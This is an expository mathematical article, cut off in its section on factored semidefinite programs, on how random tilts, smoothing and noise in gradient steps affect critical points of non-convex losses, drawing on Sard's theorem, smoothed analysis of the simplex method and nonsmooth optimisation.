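# Randomly perturbing a non-convex loss to make its landscape benign: where smoothed analysis works and where it fails

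## Critical points, smoothed analysis and what it means to perturb a loss

Randomly perturbing a non-convex loss is a technique from optimisation theory for minimising a function f of many variables, such as the loss of a neural network, which measures how badly the network fits its training data. A non-convex f can have separate valleys, passes between them and plateaus, and no known efficient method finds the lowest point of every such function. The technique adds a small random function p to f and minimises f + p instead. The aim is to prove that f + p has a shape that makes it easier to minimise, and that its lowest point is still nearly lowest for f. The technique grew out of smoothed analysis, which judges algorithms on inputs with a little random noise, and was first applied to neural networks in theorems on two-layer networks with quadratic activation.

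### Critical points and their curvature

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives of f at x, and a *critical point* is a point where the gradient is zero. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of f along perpendicular directions. A negative eigenvalue means that f bends downwards along some line through the point, so that a small step along that line in either direction lowers the loss. A critical point with a negative eigenvalue is a *strict saddle*. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use the example

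f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²,

whose Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. Its critical points are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). At the origin the entries are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle with an escape along the y-axis. At the other two points the entries are 1 and 2, and both points are minima with the value −¼.

A critical point is *degenerate* if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Both x³ and x⁴ have a degenerate critical point at 0, since their second derivatives are 0 there. This point is the global minimum of x⁴, but it is not even a local minimum of x³, which decreases without bound as x goes to −∞. A *second-order point* is a critical point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Every local minimum is a second-order point, and so is the critical point of x³.

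Some second-order points are true local minima but still have a higher loss than the global minimum. The function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has a global minimum near −1, with a value of about −0.3, and another local minimum near 1, with a value of about 0.3. The one near 1 is a *spurious local minimum*. Its second derivative is about 7, so it is far from degenerate, and no small perturbation will remove it. A further linear term would need a slope above 1.24 to do so, about four times the slope already there.

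A landscape is *benign* if every second-order point is a global minimum. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, point out that this holds whenever all local minima are global and all other critical points are strict saddles. They give the example of finding the leading eigenvector of a positive semidefinite matrix M by minimising ½‖xxᵀ − M‖², which is half the sum of squared differences between the entries of xxᵀ and M. The gradient is 2(xxᵀ − M)x and the Hessian is 2(‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M). If M is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the critical points are the origin, (±√2, 0) and (0, ±1). The Hessian has eigenvalues −4 and −2 at the origin, −2 and 4 at (0, ±1), and 8 and 2 at (±√2, 0). Only (±√2, 0) are second-order points, and they are the global minima. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, counts such "benign nonconvexity"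 among the reasons why optimisation often goes better in practice than worst-case theory suggests.

If both entries of M are 1, rotating x no longer changes the function's value. The minima form the unit circle, and the Hessian at each of them has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue comes only from the rotational symmetry. Zeros of this kind do not count as degeneracy, since all points on the circle are equally good solutions.

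### What gradient descent reaches, and how fast

Gradient descent repeats the step x ← x − η∇f(x) with a small step size η. If the gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, then with η = 1/ℓ the norm of the gradient falls below a tolerance ε at least once within ℓ(f(x₀) − min f)/ε² steps, regardless of the number of variables. The point where this happens may not be near a minimum, because the gradient is also small near a saddle.

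Close to a critical point, one gradient descent step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so displacements shrink along directions of positive curvature and grow along directions of negative curvature. A run can therefore converge to a strict saddle only if its initial displacement has no component along the directions of negative curvature. In the two-variable example of Lee and colleagues, only runs that start on the x-axis converge to the saddle, and a random starting point lies on that axis with probability 0. They extend the argument from the neighbourhood of the saddle to the whole space, showing that for any twice differentiable f and any step size below 1/ℓ, gradient descent from a random start converges to a given strict saddle with probability 0.

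How long the escape takes is another matter. Suppose that the curvature along the escaping direction is −γ and the displacement begins at a tiny δ. It grows by a factor 1 + γ/ℓ per step, so it needs about (ℓ/γ)·log(1/δ) steps to reach size 1. A flat saddle is slow, and a start very close to the non-escaping directions is slow as well. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, showed that the delays can add up to exponential time even for natural random starts and functions that are not pathological. Random noise in the steps cures this. With a little Gaussian noise added to every gradient, Jin and colleagues prove that the method visits an *approximate second-order point*, one where

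‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and every eigenvalue of ∇²f(x) is at least −√(ρε),

where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The number of steps is again of order ℓ(f(x₀) − min f)/ε², up to factors logarithmic in the dimension and the other parameters. An accelerated variant brings the dependence on ε down to ε^(−7/4), as Wright reports.

An algorithm with a finite budget can distinguish a saddle of curvature −0.0001 from a second-order point only if the threshold √(ρε) is below 0.0001, and lowering the threshold requires more steps. In the eigenvector problem with diagonal entries 1 + g and 1, the saddles at (0, ±1) have curvature −2g, so escape takes time proportional to 1/g. Stopping at one of these saddles does little harm when g is small, because its loss exceeds the minimum by only g + g²/2. In other functions, a saddle that is just as slow to escape can have a loss far above the minimum.

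### Why a degenerate point defeats the guarantee

The function x³ + ¾x⁴ has its minimum value, −¼, at x = −1 and, like x³, has a shoulder at 0. Near the shoulder, gradient descent replaces x by roughly x − 3ηx², so from a small positive start the iterates move slowly towards 0 and never cross it. A whole interval of starting points therefore leads to the shoulder, whereas the starting points that lead to a strict saddle have zero volume. Noise in the steps may push the iterates past 0, but the theorem on approximate second-order points does not guarantee this, because the shoulder is already a second-order point.

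There are subtler cases in two variables. The monkey saddle y³ − 3x²y has three valleys leading down from the origin (two for the monkey's legs and one for its tail), and its Hessian there is the zero matrix. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) also gives the function x²y + y², which is at least 0 near the origin along every straight line through it. The origin is still not a minimum, because the function equals −¼x⁴ along the curve y = −½x². Third derivatives are enough to rule out a minimum at the origin for the monkey saddle, but not for x²y + y².

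One could try to classify degenerate points by testing higher derivatives. Anandkumar and Ge give an algorithm that converges to points which pass the third-order test, but they prove that finding a point which passes the fourth-order test is NP-hard even for well-behaved functions. Degenerate points arise in machine learning when a network has more neurons than the task needs and a neuron has zero weights or two neurons have the same weights. The plateaus around these points slow training. Instead of testing more derivatives, one can try to perturb f slightly so that no degenerate points remain.

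### Smoothed analysis

The precedent comes from linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function cᵀx subject to linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. These inequalities define a polyhedron, and the simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the objective until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice the number of steps, called pivots, grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Klee and Minty built a deformed cube on which the standard version of the method takes exponentially many pivots, and researchers have since found similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner.

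Average-case analysis gave polynomial bounds for random linear programs, but random linear programs look nothing like real ones. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, work first presented in 2001, took a middle course. Let C(x) be the running time on input x, and let g be a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The three measures are then

worst case: max over x of C(x),

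average case: E[C(x)] for x drawn from a fixed distribution,

smoothed: max over x of E[C(x + σ‖x‖g)].

In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst input, and random noise of relative size σ then perturbs it. As σ goes to 0, this becomes worst-case analysis, and when σ is so large that the noise dominates the input, it becomes an average over random inputs. When σ is small, the noise stays within a tiny neighbourhood of the chosen input, so a good smoothed bound implies that most inputs in every such neighbourhood are easy, which is much more than an average over the whole space can establish. Spielman and Teng proved that the shadow-vertex simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ.

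Their polynomial was enormous. For d variables and n inequalities it comes to about σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, by the count of Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, who hold the best current bound. They scale the problem so that each row of (A, b) has length at most 1, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry, and find a simplex method that needs on average

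O(σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) log(n)^(7/4))

pivots when σ is small. Cutting the noise a hundredfold multiplies this bound by 10, where it multiplied the original one by 10⁶⁰. They also construct inputs, with about (4/σ)^d inequalities, on which every simplex method needs a number of pivots proportional to σ^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent of σ is therefore final. The gain over the previous record, σ^(−3/2), came from a random choice inside the algorithm, which picks one of its two guiding objectives by chance.

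### Noise in the data and noise added on purpose

A theorem of this kind can be used in two ways, which need different defences. The first, which Spielman and Teng had in mind, assumes that real problems come from "inherently noisy" data, so they are already perturbed and the user need not add noise. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, dispute this for linear programs. In most practical instances fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero, so such instances have probability 0 under the noise model. Perturbing only the non-zero entries does not solve the problem, because Klee and Minty's cube keeps its exponentially long path under constant-size noise of that sort, at least for one well-known pivot rule. It is also doubtful that the noise in different entries is independent. In a benchmark problem called PILOT4,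 changing the untidy-looking coefficients of one constraint independently by 0.1% makes the old solution violate that constraint by 150% on average, which suggests that the coefficients are related in ways the modeller meant to keep.

The objection also applies outside linear programming. Many theorems about losses hold for *almost every* input, meaning every input outside a set of zero volume. They therefore hold with probability 1 when the input is drawn from any continuous distribution. But a structured input can fall in that zero-volume set because of its structure.

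The other use of noise is to add it deliberately, as simplex software has long done. According to Bach and colleagues, every major modern solver randomly shifts its bounds or its objective by amounts similar to its error tolerance, commonly about 10⁻⁶. This makes the solvers faster and removes degenerate corners, where the method could otherwise cycle. Bach and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for a simplex method that perturbs only the right-hand side b and leaves the sparse matrix A unchanged. Their proof assumes that the problem is well scaled, but not that the data are naturally noisy. Adding noise deliberately means that the solver solves a slightly different problem, so the difference has to be bounded. Natural noise requires no such bound because the noisy problem is the one the user wanted to solve.

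### Objective, iterates or average

Noise can be added to a non-convex minimisation problem in more than one place, and papers use "perturbed" and "smoothed" for at least three different operations.

One can perturb the objective once. Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *From Worst-Case to Smoothed Complexity in Continuous Optimization*, carry Spielman and Teng's formula over in this form. They take the worst function f in a class and average, over the noise, the number of steps that an algorithm needs on

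f(x) + (σ²/2)(x − c)ᵀW(x − c),

where c is a fixed centre and W a random positive semidefinite matrix. The draw happens before the algorithm starts, and the algorithm then faces one fixed function with critical points of its own. A *linear tilt*, which adds wᵀx for a random vector w, works the same way, and for any twice differentiable f it leaves no degenerate critical points, with probability 1.

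One can instead perturb the iterates, as in the noisy gradient descent of Jin and colleagues, where each step is x ← x − η(∇f(x) + ξ) with a fresh random ξ. This leaves the function and its critical points unchanged. The noise only helps the iterates escape critical points that have a direction of negative curvature.

The third option is to average the loss over a neighbourhood, which mathematicians call convolution. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (Vardhan and Stich, 2022) defines the averaged function at x as the expectation of f(x − u) over a random shift u. There is no need to compute this function exactly, because the gradient of f at a randomly shifted point is, on average, the gradient of the averaged function. The averaged function is deterministic, and averaging mainly smooths out fine ripples. Averaging over a Gaussian of standard deviation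 s shrinks a ripple cos(kx) by the factor exp(−k²s²/2). *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) combines averaging with noise on the iterates. The averaging deals with the shallow local minima that arise because a finite sample only approximates the true loss, and the noise deals with saddles.

Of the three operations, only the linear tilt changes the monkey saddle y³ − 3x²y. Averaging over an isotropic Gaussian of variance s² adds 3s²y through the first term and subtracts 3s²y through the second, so the function stays the same, including its degenerate critical point. By construction, noise on the iterates also leaves the function unchanged. A linear tilt of length w, in any direction, replaces the degenerate point with two critical points at distance √(w/3) from the origin. The Hessian at each has eigenvalues 2√(3w) and −2√(3w), so both are strict saddles.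 With w = 0.0003 the negative curvature is −0.06, which allows a slow escape, and the escape slows further as w shrinks.

### How good the perturbed minimum is

Suppose that the added term p is never negative. Let x* minimise f and let x̂ minimise f + p. Then

f(x̂) ≤ f(x̂) + p(x̂) ≤ f(x*) + p(x*) = min f + p(x*).

The first step uses p(x̂) ≥ 0, and the second uses the fact that the perturbed loss at x̂ is no larger than at x*. Neither step requires convexity or smoothness. If an algorithm stops at a point x whose perturbed loss is within δ of the perturbed minimum, the same argument gives f(x) ≤ min f + δ + p(x*). Cortild and Cartis state the inequality in this form for their random quadratic and call the loss of accuracy the *perturbation bias*. For p(x) = (s/2)‖x‖² with s = 0.0001 and a minimiser x* at distance 10 from the origin, the bias is at most 0.005. The bound depends on p(x*),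 and x* is unknown, so theorems of this type tend to assume some limit on how far away x* can lie.

The argument as it stands does not cover a linear tilt p(x) = wᵀx, because the tilt takes negative values. Keeping p(x̂) in the calculation gives f(x̂) ≤ min f + wᵀ(x* − x̂) ≤ min f + ‖w‖·‖x* − x̂‖, so we also need to bound the distance from x* to the new minimiser x̂. That minimiser may not exist. If f is bounded, f + p is unbounded below for any non-zero w.

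The inequality applies to global minimisers of f + p, but algorithms find second-order points. Applying it to an algorithm's output therefore requires a proof that f + p is benign, which does not follow from p being small and non-negative. For example, adding (s/2)x² to x³ + ¾x⁴, with s small and positive, gives a global minimum near −1, where the original loss is within s/2 of optimal, as the inequality requires. But it also raises the second derivative at 0 from 0 to s, which turns the shoulder there into a non-degenerate spurious local minimum. If an algorithm settles at 0, the original loss is ¼ above its minimum, however small s is.

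## Adding a random linear term to an arbitrary smooth function

A linear tilt splits the monkey saddle into two strict saddles, and it does something similar to every function with continuous second derivatives. Write

f_a(x) = f(x) − a·x

for the tilted function, where the vector a has one entry for each of the d variables. For almost every a, every critical point of f_a is non-degenerate. This follows from a theorem that Arthur Sard published in 1942. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, treat it as the classical reason to expect only local minima and strict saddles in a typical smooth problem, though they add that it does not excuse anyone from checking a concrete loss.

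### Sard's theorem applied to the gradient

Tilting f to f_a(x) = f(x) − ⟨a, x⟩ shifts the gradient by a constant and does not change the Hessian, so ∇f_a = ∇f − a and ∇²f_a = ∇²f. A point x is therefore a critical point of f_a exactly when ∇f(x) = a, and it is degenerate when ∇²f(x) is also singular. The Hessian of f is the derivative of the map G(x) = ∇f(x). So f_a has a degenerate critical point exactly when a is a value that G takes at a point where its derivative is singular. By Sard's theorem, the set of such values has zero volume.

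The proof is short when a map goes between spaces of equal dimension, as it does here. We divide a unit cube into N^d small cubes of side 1/N and keep those that contain a point with a singular Hessian. Near such a point G is almost linear, and its linear part flattens the small cube into a piece of a (d − 1)-dimensional plane with diameter of order 1/N. The deviation from linearity is at most ω/N, where ω goes to 0 as N grows. The image of the small cube therefore fits into a slab whose volume is at most a constant times (1/N)^(d−1) · ω/N = ω/N^d. Since we keep at most N^d cubes, the total volume of their images is at most a constant times ω, which goes to 0. The theorem follows because countably many unit cubes cover the whole space.

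For almost every tilt, then, the second-order test is conclusive at every critical point of f_a, so every second-order point is a strict local minimum. The critical points are isolated, because G is one-to-one near any point where its derivative is invertible. By the result of Lee and colleagues, with probability 1, gradient descent on f_a from a random start converges to a local minimum if it converges.

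A tilt also removes the zero eigenvalues that come from symmetry. The function ½‖xxᵀ − I‖² in two variables has a circle of minima. A tilt a of small length α leaves a single minimum in the direction of a, with eigenvalues of about 4 and α, and creates a saddle on the opposite side with an eigenvalue of about −α. The tilt doesn't lead to a better solution, since all points on the circle were equally good, and gradient descent may now slow down near the saddle.

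The result for almost every tilt applies to one fixed function. If the function changes with a parameter t, as x³ − tx does, the tilted function is x³ − (t + a)x, which has a degenerate critical point at t = −a for every a. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (2026) traces theorems of this kind back to Spingarn and Rockafellar, who in 1979 tilted the objective of a constrained problem, shifted its constraints by constants, and showed that the standard regularity conditions then hold almost surely. According to the same paper, no comparable theory exists yet for problems that depend on a parameter.

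### The two fates of x³

The critical points of x³ − ax satisfy 3x² = a. If a is negative, there are none, so the degenerate critical point of x³ at 0 is gone. If a is positive, there are two, at ±√(a/3), where the second derivative 6x equals ±2√(3a). The left one is a local maximum, and the right one is a local minimum that x³ did not have.

Let a be uniform on [−δ, δ]. A critical point with curvature below τ exists only when 0 < a < τ²/12, which has probability τ²/(24δ) if τ² ≤ 12δ. For δ = τ = 0.01 this is about 0.0004, so nearly degenerate points are rare.

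The new local minimum is more serious. On x³ + ¾x⁴, a tilt with negative a removes the shoulder at 0, and a tilt with positive a turns it into a spurious local minimum, however small a is. Each happens with probability 1/2. With a single shoulder, one can draw several tilts and keep the best result. But the sum of d copies of this function, one for each variable, has a benign landscape after tilting only if all d entries of a are negative, which has probability 2^(−d). Sard's theorem guarantees that the tilt removes every degenerate critical point, but it doesn't rule out creating a spurious local minimum in the process.

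### How much curvature remains in d dimensions

Suppose that the Hessian has norm at most L on a ball of radius R, and call a point of this ball nearly degenerate if the Hessian there has an eigenvalue of absolute value below τ. Near x, the map G multiplies volumes by |det ∇²f(x)|, the product of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. At a nearly degenerate point this product is at most τL^(d−1). The values of G at all nearly degenerate points together therefore have a volume of at most τL^(d−1) times the volume of the ball. If a is uniform on a ball of radius δ, dividing by the volume of that ball gives

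P(f_a has a nearly degenerate critical point) ≤ τL^(d−1)·R^d/δ^d = (τ/L)·(LR/δ)^d.

With failure probability p, we can guarantee only the curvature τ = pL(δ/LR)^d. For L = R = 1, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.01, this is 10⁻⁴ for one variable and 10⁻²² for ten. Since escape times grow like 1/τ, the guarantee for ten variables is useless in practice. A larger δ improves the curvature but reduces accuracy, since the minimiser of f_a on the ball can be worse than the minimiser of f by up to 2δR.

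For some functions, the failure probability is far below the bound. One example is f(x) = x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴, with each aᵢ drawn uniformly from [−δ, δ]. The tilted function has one critical point, where the curvature in direction i is 12(|aᵢ|/4)^(2/3). The chance that this curvature is below τ is 4(τ/12)^(3/2)/δ for each direction, so the chance that it is below τ in at least one direction is at most d times that. For a fixed failure probability p, the guaranteed curvature therefore falls as d^(−2/3) rather than exponentially in d. With δ = p = 0.01, it is 0.01 for one variable and 0.0001 for a thousand.

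No argument can give such a rate for all smooth functions, because the following construction nearly matches the volume bound. Fill the ball of radius R with small balls of radius 4δ/L. In the inner half of the j-th small ball, in coordinates centred on it, let f have the gradient

(Lx₁, …, Lx_{d−1}, cⱼ − τx_d),

and let f fade smoothly to zero towards the edge, which keeps the Hessian norm within a constant multiple of L. For a tilt a of length at most δ, the j-th ball contains a critical point of f_a whenever the last entry of a is within τδ/L of cⱼ. This point is a saddle whose only direction of escape has curvature −τ. About L/τ balls with evenly spaced cⱼ are enough to catch every tilt, and there is room for roughly (LR/8δ)^d of them. For LR/δ = 100 and ten variables, that is more than 10¹⁰ balls, so there is a function on which every tilt of length at most δ leaves a saddle with curvature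 −10⁻¹⁰L. The exponential dependence on d therefore belongs to the worst functions and is not a weakness of the proof. A usable guarantee in many dimensions has to draw on the structure of a particular loss.

A further difficulty is that algorithms stop at approximate second-order points. When a is slightly negative, the function x³ − ax has no critical point, but at 0 its slope is only |a| and its curvature is 0. An algorithm that accepts gradients up to ε can therefore stop at 0 if |a| ≤ ε. The probability that a is negative and this close to 0 is ε/(2δ), so δ must be much larger than ε to make this unlikely. In d dimensions, a must be at least ε away from every bad value of G. This can fail even when the bad values have small volume, because a very thin set can still pass within ε of every possible tilt. The relevant quantity is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the bad values.

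Yosef Yomdin proved bounds on this number and stated a quantitative version of the theorem on tilts. Loi and Phien give a proof of that version in *The Quantitative Morse Theorem* (2012). They take a function on the unit ball whose derivatives up to order k ≥ 3 are at most K, and perturb it by a linear tilt and small bumps of total size at most ε. By the theorem, some such perturbation makes the absolute values of the Hessian eigenvalues at critical points, the distances between critical points and the differences between their values all exceed positive constants. For fixed d and k, these constants depend only on K and ε. The perturbed function also has a property that an algorithm needs, which is that every point with a sufficiently small gradient lies close to a true critical point.

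But their printed proof has gaps. The covering estimate excludes only tilts for which all eigenvalues are small at some critical point, so it bounds the largest eigenvalue in absolute value away from zero, but not the smallest. The volume bound above repairs this step. The statement about small gradients needs a more careful choice of tilt than the proof makes. For example, x³ + sx with a tiny positive s has a small gradient at 0 but no critical points. The theorem also gives no usable constants, because the construction with small balls limits any such constant.

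### Bad minima survive

An arbitrarily small tilt can remove a degenerate critical point, but a non-degenerate minimum survives any sufficiently small tilt. Suppose x̄ is a local minimum of f and all Hessian eigenvalues are at least μ within distance r of it. On the sphere of radius r around x̄, the outward component of the gradient is then at least μr, and a tilt changes it by at most ‖a‖. If ‖a‖ < μr, the tilted function still rises outwards everywhere on the sphere, so it has a local minimum inside. By the implicit function theorem, this minimum is approximately x̄ + H⁻¹a, where H is the Hessian at x̄.

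Adding a slope s = 0.01 to (x² − 1)² + 0.3x moves its spurious minimum near x = 1 by only about 0.0014. The critical points satisfy 4x − 4x³ = 0.3 + s. For positive x, the left-hand side is at most 8/(3√3) ≈ 1.54, at x = 1/√3, so the right-hand well disappears only when s exceeds about 1.24. A much smaller negative slope is enough to do harm, since at s = −0.3 the right-hand well is already as deep as the left-hand one. Some theorems rely on perturbations large enough to remove bad minima, as for spin-glass losses, but these perturbations change the problem substantially.

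### The minimiser can jump or disappear

As s passes −0.3 in this example, the global minimiser jumps from −1 to 1, while the minimum value changes continuously. For general f, the minimum value m(a) = min over x of f(x) − a·x is a minimum of linear functions of a, so it is concave. If f is continuous and x ranges over a closed, bounded set, m is finite everywhere, and a finite concave function is continuous and has a gradient at almost every a. Where the gradient exists, it equals −x̂ for every global minimiser x̂, so there can be only one. The global minimiser is therefore unique for almost every tilt, and it jumps at tilts where m has a kink.

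Jumps cannot be too frequent, though. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) use this fact in *Online Non-Convex Learning* to analyse a learner who faces a new loss in each round and plays the global minimiser of the sum of past losses plus a random tilt. The argument is simplest for one variable on an interval of length D. Let x(a) be the minimiser of f − ax, and let y(a) be the minimiser after adding a new loss g with slope at most B. Both minimisers move only to the right as a grows. Raising a by slightly more than B moves both at least as far right as the rightmost one was before. The intervals between x and y at tilts spaced this far apart therefore do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most D. Averaged over tilts in a range of width S, the gap between x and y is at most about BD/S.

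In d dimensions, Suggala and Netrapalli obtain an average movement of order Bd²D/S, where S is now the mean size of each entry of the tilt and D is the side of the box that contains x. This is polynomial in d, whereas the bound on curvature was exponential. But the result applies only to the global minimiser, which the learner gets from an oracle. The oracle may be slightly inaccurate, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find even an approximate global minimiser of a non-convex loss.

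On an unbounded domain, a tilt can also destroy the minimum. The function (uv − 1)² is 0 along the curve v = 1/u. On that curve, (uv − 1)² − au equals −au, which goes to −∞ as u goes to infinity with the same sign as a. The tilted function is therefore unbounded below for every non-zero a, however small. Its only critical point is (0, −a/2), a strict saddle whose eigenvalues are close to 2 and −2 when a is small. This critical point is non-degenerate, as Sard's theorem guarantees for almost every tilt, but the function has no minimum. Unbounded valleys like this one are common in machine learning, because multiplying one layer of a network by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant often leaves the output unchanged.

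Davis and Drusvyatskiy quote a classical theorem whose assumptions exclude both problems. The minimiser moves smoothly with the tilt if the points with low loss stay within a bounded region for all nearby tilts, the original minimiser is unique, and the loss grows at least quadratically around it. Boundedness fails for (uv − 1)², and uniqueness fails at a jump.

### A tilt inside weight decay

An extra quadratic term prevents the escape to infinity. Neural network training often includes one already in the form of weight decay, a penalty γ‖θ‖² on the parameters θ. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, centre this penalty on a random point. Since

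γ‖θ + θ₀‖² = γ‖θ‖² + 2γθ₀·θ + constant,

their method, which they call syre, amounts to ordinary weight decay plus a random linear tilt. If the loss has continuous second derivatives and θ₀ is Gaussian, Sard's theorem applies, and the penalised loss has no degenerate critical points with probability 1. If the loss is also non-negative, the penalised loss has a minimum.

Ziyin and colleagues aim to remove symmetries from the loss. The small network θ₁tanh(θ₂x) gives the same output when both parameters change sign, so at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot leave. In larger networks, two neurons with identical weights stay identical during training, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Weight decay makes this worse by pulling parameters towards such symmetric points. For losses with countably many such mirror symmetries, and under a mild further condition, Ziyin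 and colleagues prove that syre removes all the symmetries with probability 1. At a formerly symmetric point, the gradient now pushes the parameters away from symmetry with a strength of order γσ₀, where σ₀ is the size of the entries of θ₀. They recommend a σ₀ one hundred times smaller than the usual random initial weights.

On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network performs about equally well with and without the tilt as long as σ₀ is below a fifth of the initialisation scale. The tilt matters more in self-supervised training on CIFAR-100, where it reduced the share of the learned features' eigenvalues that were close to zero from 70% to none. It also raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the last layer's features from 22.2% to as much as 32.5%. A classifier on the previous layer's features reaches 46.8%, so removing the symmetry closed about two fifths of the gap between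 the two layers.

A small tilt cannot remove a non-degenerate minimum, which limits what such a method can do. If weight decay is strong enough to make a collapsed state such a minimum, the tilt only shifts it by an amount of order σ₀. In experiments with a four-layer network, Ziyin and colleagues indeed found that syre shifted the eigenvalues of the features by an amount proportional to σ₀. A modest change can therefore greatly improve a count of eigenvalues above a tiny threshold, so the classifier's accuracy is stronger evidence than that count.

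### Functions with kinks

ReLU networks, which use the activation max(0, x), have losses with kinks where the gradient does not exist. A *subgradient* of f at x is a vector v for which the linear function f(x) + v·(y − x) is at most f(y) for y near x, up to an error that shrinks faster than ‖y − x‖. The subgradients of |x| at 0 are all the slopes in [−1, 1]. A point is critical if 0 is a subgradient of f at that point.

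For *semialgebraic* functions, whose graphs can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, a dimension count replaces the volume argument. Consider the pairs (x, v) in which v is a subgradient at x or a limit of subgradients at points approaching x. These pairs form a set of dimension d, the same dimension as the space of tilts. The critical points of f_a are the points x paired with v = a. Above almost every a, the set consists of finitely many smooth sheets. Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis (2015), in *Generic minimizing behavior in semi-algebraic optimization*, conclude that for almost every a, f_a has at most N critical points, where N does not depend on a, and each critical point moves smoothly with a. For such a, f_a also grows at least quadratically around every local minimum.

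Some such assumption is necessary. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues describe a convex function of one variable with a continuous first derivative whose minimiser moves at an unbounded rate near every tilt. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2010), in *Generic nondegeneracy in convex optimization*, cite a function of one variable with bounded slopes near every point that, under a broader definition of subgradient, keeps a degenerate critical point for every non-zero tilt. For convex functions, they prove without any algebraic assumption that almost every tilt leaves at most one minimiser, and that 0 lies in the relative interior of the tilted function's set of subgradients there. In linear programming, this means that almost every objective has at most one optimal solution. These conditions are weaker than a non-singular Hessian, since x⁴ satisfies them at its minimum, where its second derivative is zero.

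Negative curvature is not enough for escape when there are kinks. Davis and Drusvyatskiy give the example

f(x, y) = (|x| + |y|)² − 2x²,

which decreases like −x² along the x-axis. Where x and y are both positive, the downhill flow is x′ = 2x − 2y and y′ = −2x − 2y. A start with y > (1 + √2)x reaches the y-axis, stays on it because of the kink there, and runs into the origin. The same holds in the other quadrants, so a quarter of all starting directions lead to the saddle. By contrast, |x| − y² traps only starts on the x-axis. Its critical point lies on a smooth curve, the y-axis, along which the function is smooth and bends downwards, and off which its slope is bounded away from zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy call such a curve or surface an *active manifold*, and a critical point with negative curvature along it an active strict saddle.

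They show that almost every tilt of a semialgebraic, weakly convex function leaves only local minima and active strict saddles. A function is *weakly convex* if adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex. One can check the result by hand for the example above, with tilt a = (p, q). If |p| > |q|, the tilted function has one critical point, at (−p/2, 0), and it is an active strict saddle. If |q| > |p|, there are two ordinary strict saddles and a local minimum at (0, q/2). This minimum is spurious because the function is unbounded below. As with x³, half of the tilts create a spurious minimum.

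After almost every tilt, simple algorithms avoid the remaining saddles. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove this for two methods that, in each step, minimise the loss, or a simplified model of it, plus a quadratic penalty on the distance moved. From a random start, slightly damped versions of these methods converge only to local minima. In *Active manifolds, stratifications, and convergence to local minima in nonsmooth optimization*, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2021) study the subgradient method with noise in each step, which is closer to how people train networks. This method either diverges or converges to a local minimum of the tilted function if f has bounded slopes and no downward kinks like that of −|x|. The losses of ReLU networks usually have downward kinks, so the theorem does not cover them. Davis and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds even with downward kinks.

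All of these theorems need a tilt with an independent random coefficient for every variable, and noise in a problem's data does not always provide such a tilt. Davis and Drusvyatskiy give the example of deciding whether the origin is a local minimum of xᵀAx when all entries of x must be non-negative, a problem that is computationally hard in the worst case. It has no active manifold at the origin for any A, so perturbing A cannot create one.

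## Semidefinite programs in factored form: why almost every cost matrix is safe

In semidefinite programs, noise in the data can be enough to make the landscape benign, even though it does not tilt each parameter independently. A *semidefinite program* asks for the symmetric n × n matrix X that minimises

⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m, and X ⪰ 0,

where ⟨C, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of C and X, and X ⪰ 0 means that X has no negative eigenvalue. C is the *cost matrix*. The problem is convex, so it has no spurious local minima. It becomes non-convex only when we rewrite it to save memory.

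The standard example comes from Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the n nodes of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. If C holds the edge weights and node i gets the label xᵢ = 1 or −1, the task is to minimise the sum of all Cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. This sum is ⟨C, X⟩ for X = xxᵀ, a matrix of rank 1 with ones on its diagonal. Max-Cut is NP-hard, but dropping the rank condition leaves a semidefinite program with the n constraints Xᵢᵢ = 1. A rounding method by Goemans and Williamson turns the solution of this program into a cut within a factor of 0.878 of the best one.

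### Replacing X by a thin factor

Interior-point methods, the usual solvers for these programs, run out of memory once n exceeds a few thousand. In 2003 Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro proposed writing X = UUᵀ, where U has n rows and k columns, and running a local method on U. Any such X satisfies X ⪰ 0 automatically. With n = 10,000 and k = 141, U has 1.4 million entries, while X has 50 million independent entries. In Max-Cut, each node gets a unit vector uᵢ with k entries instead of a label, and the cost is the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢ·uⱼ over all i and j.

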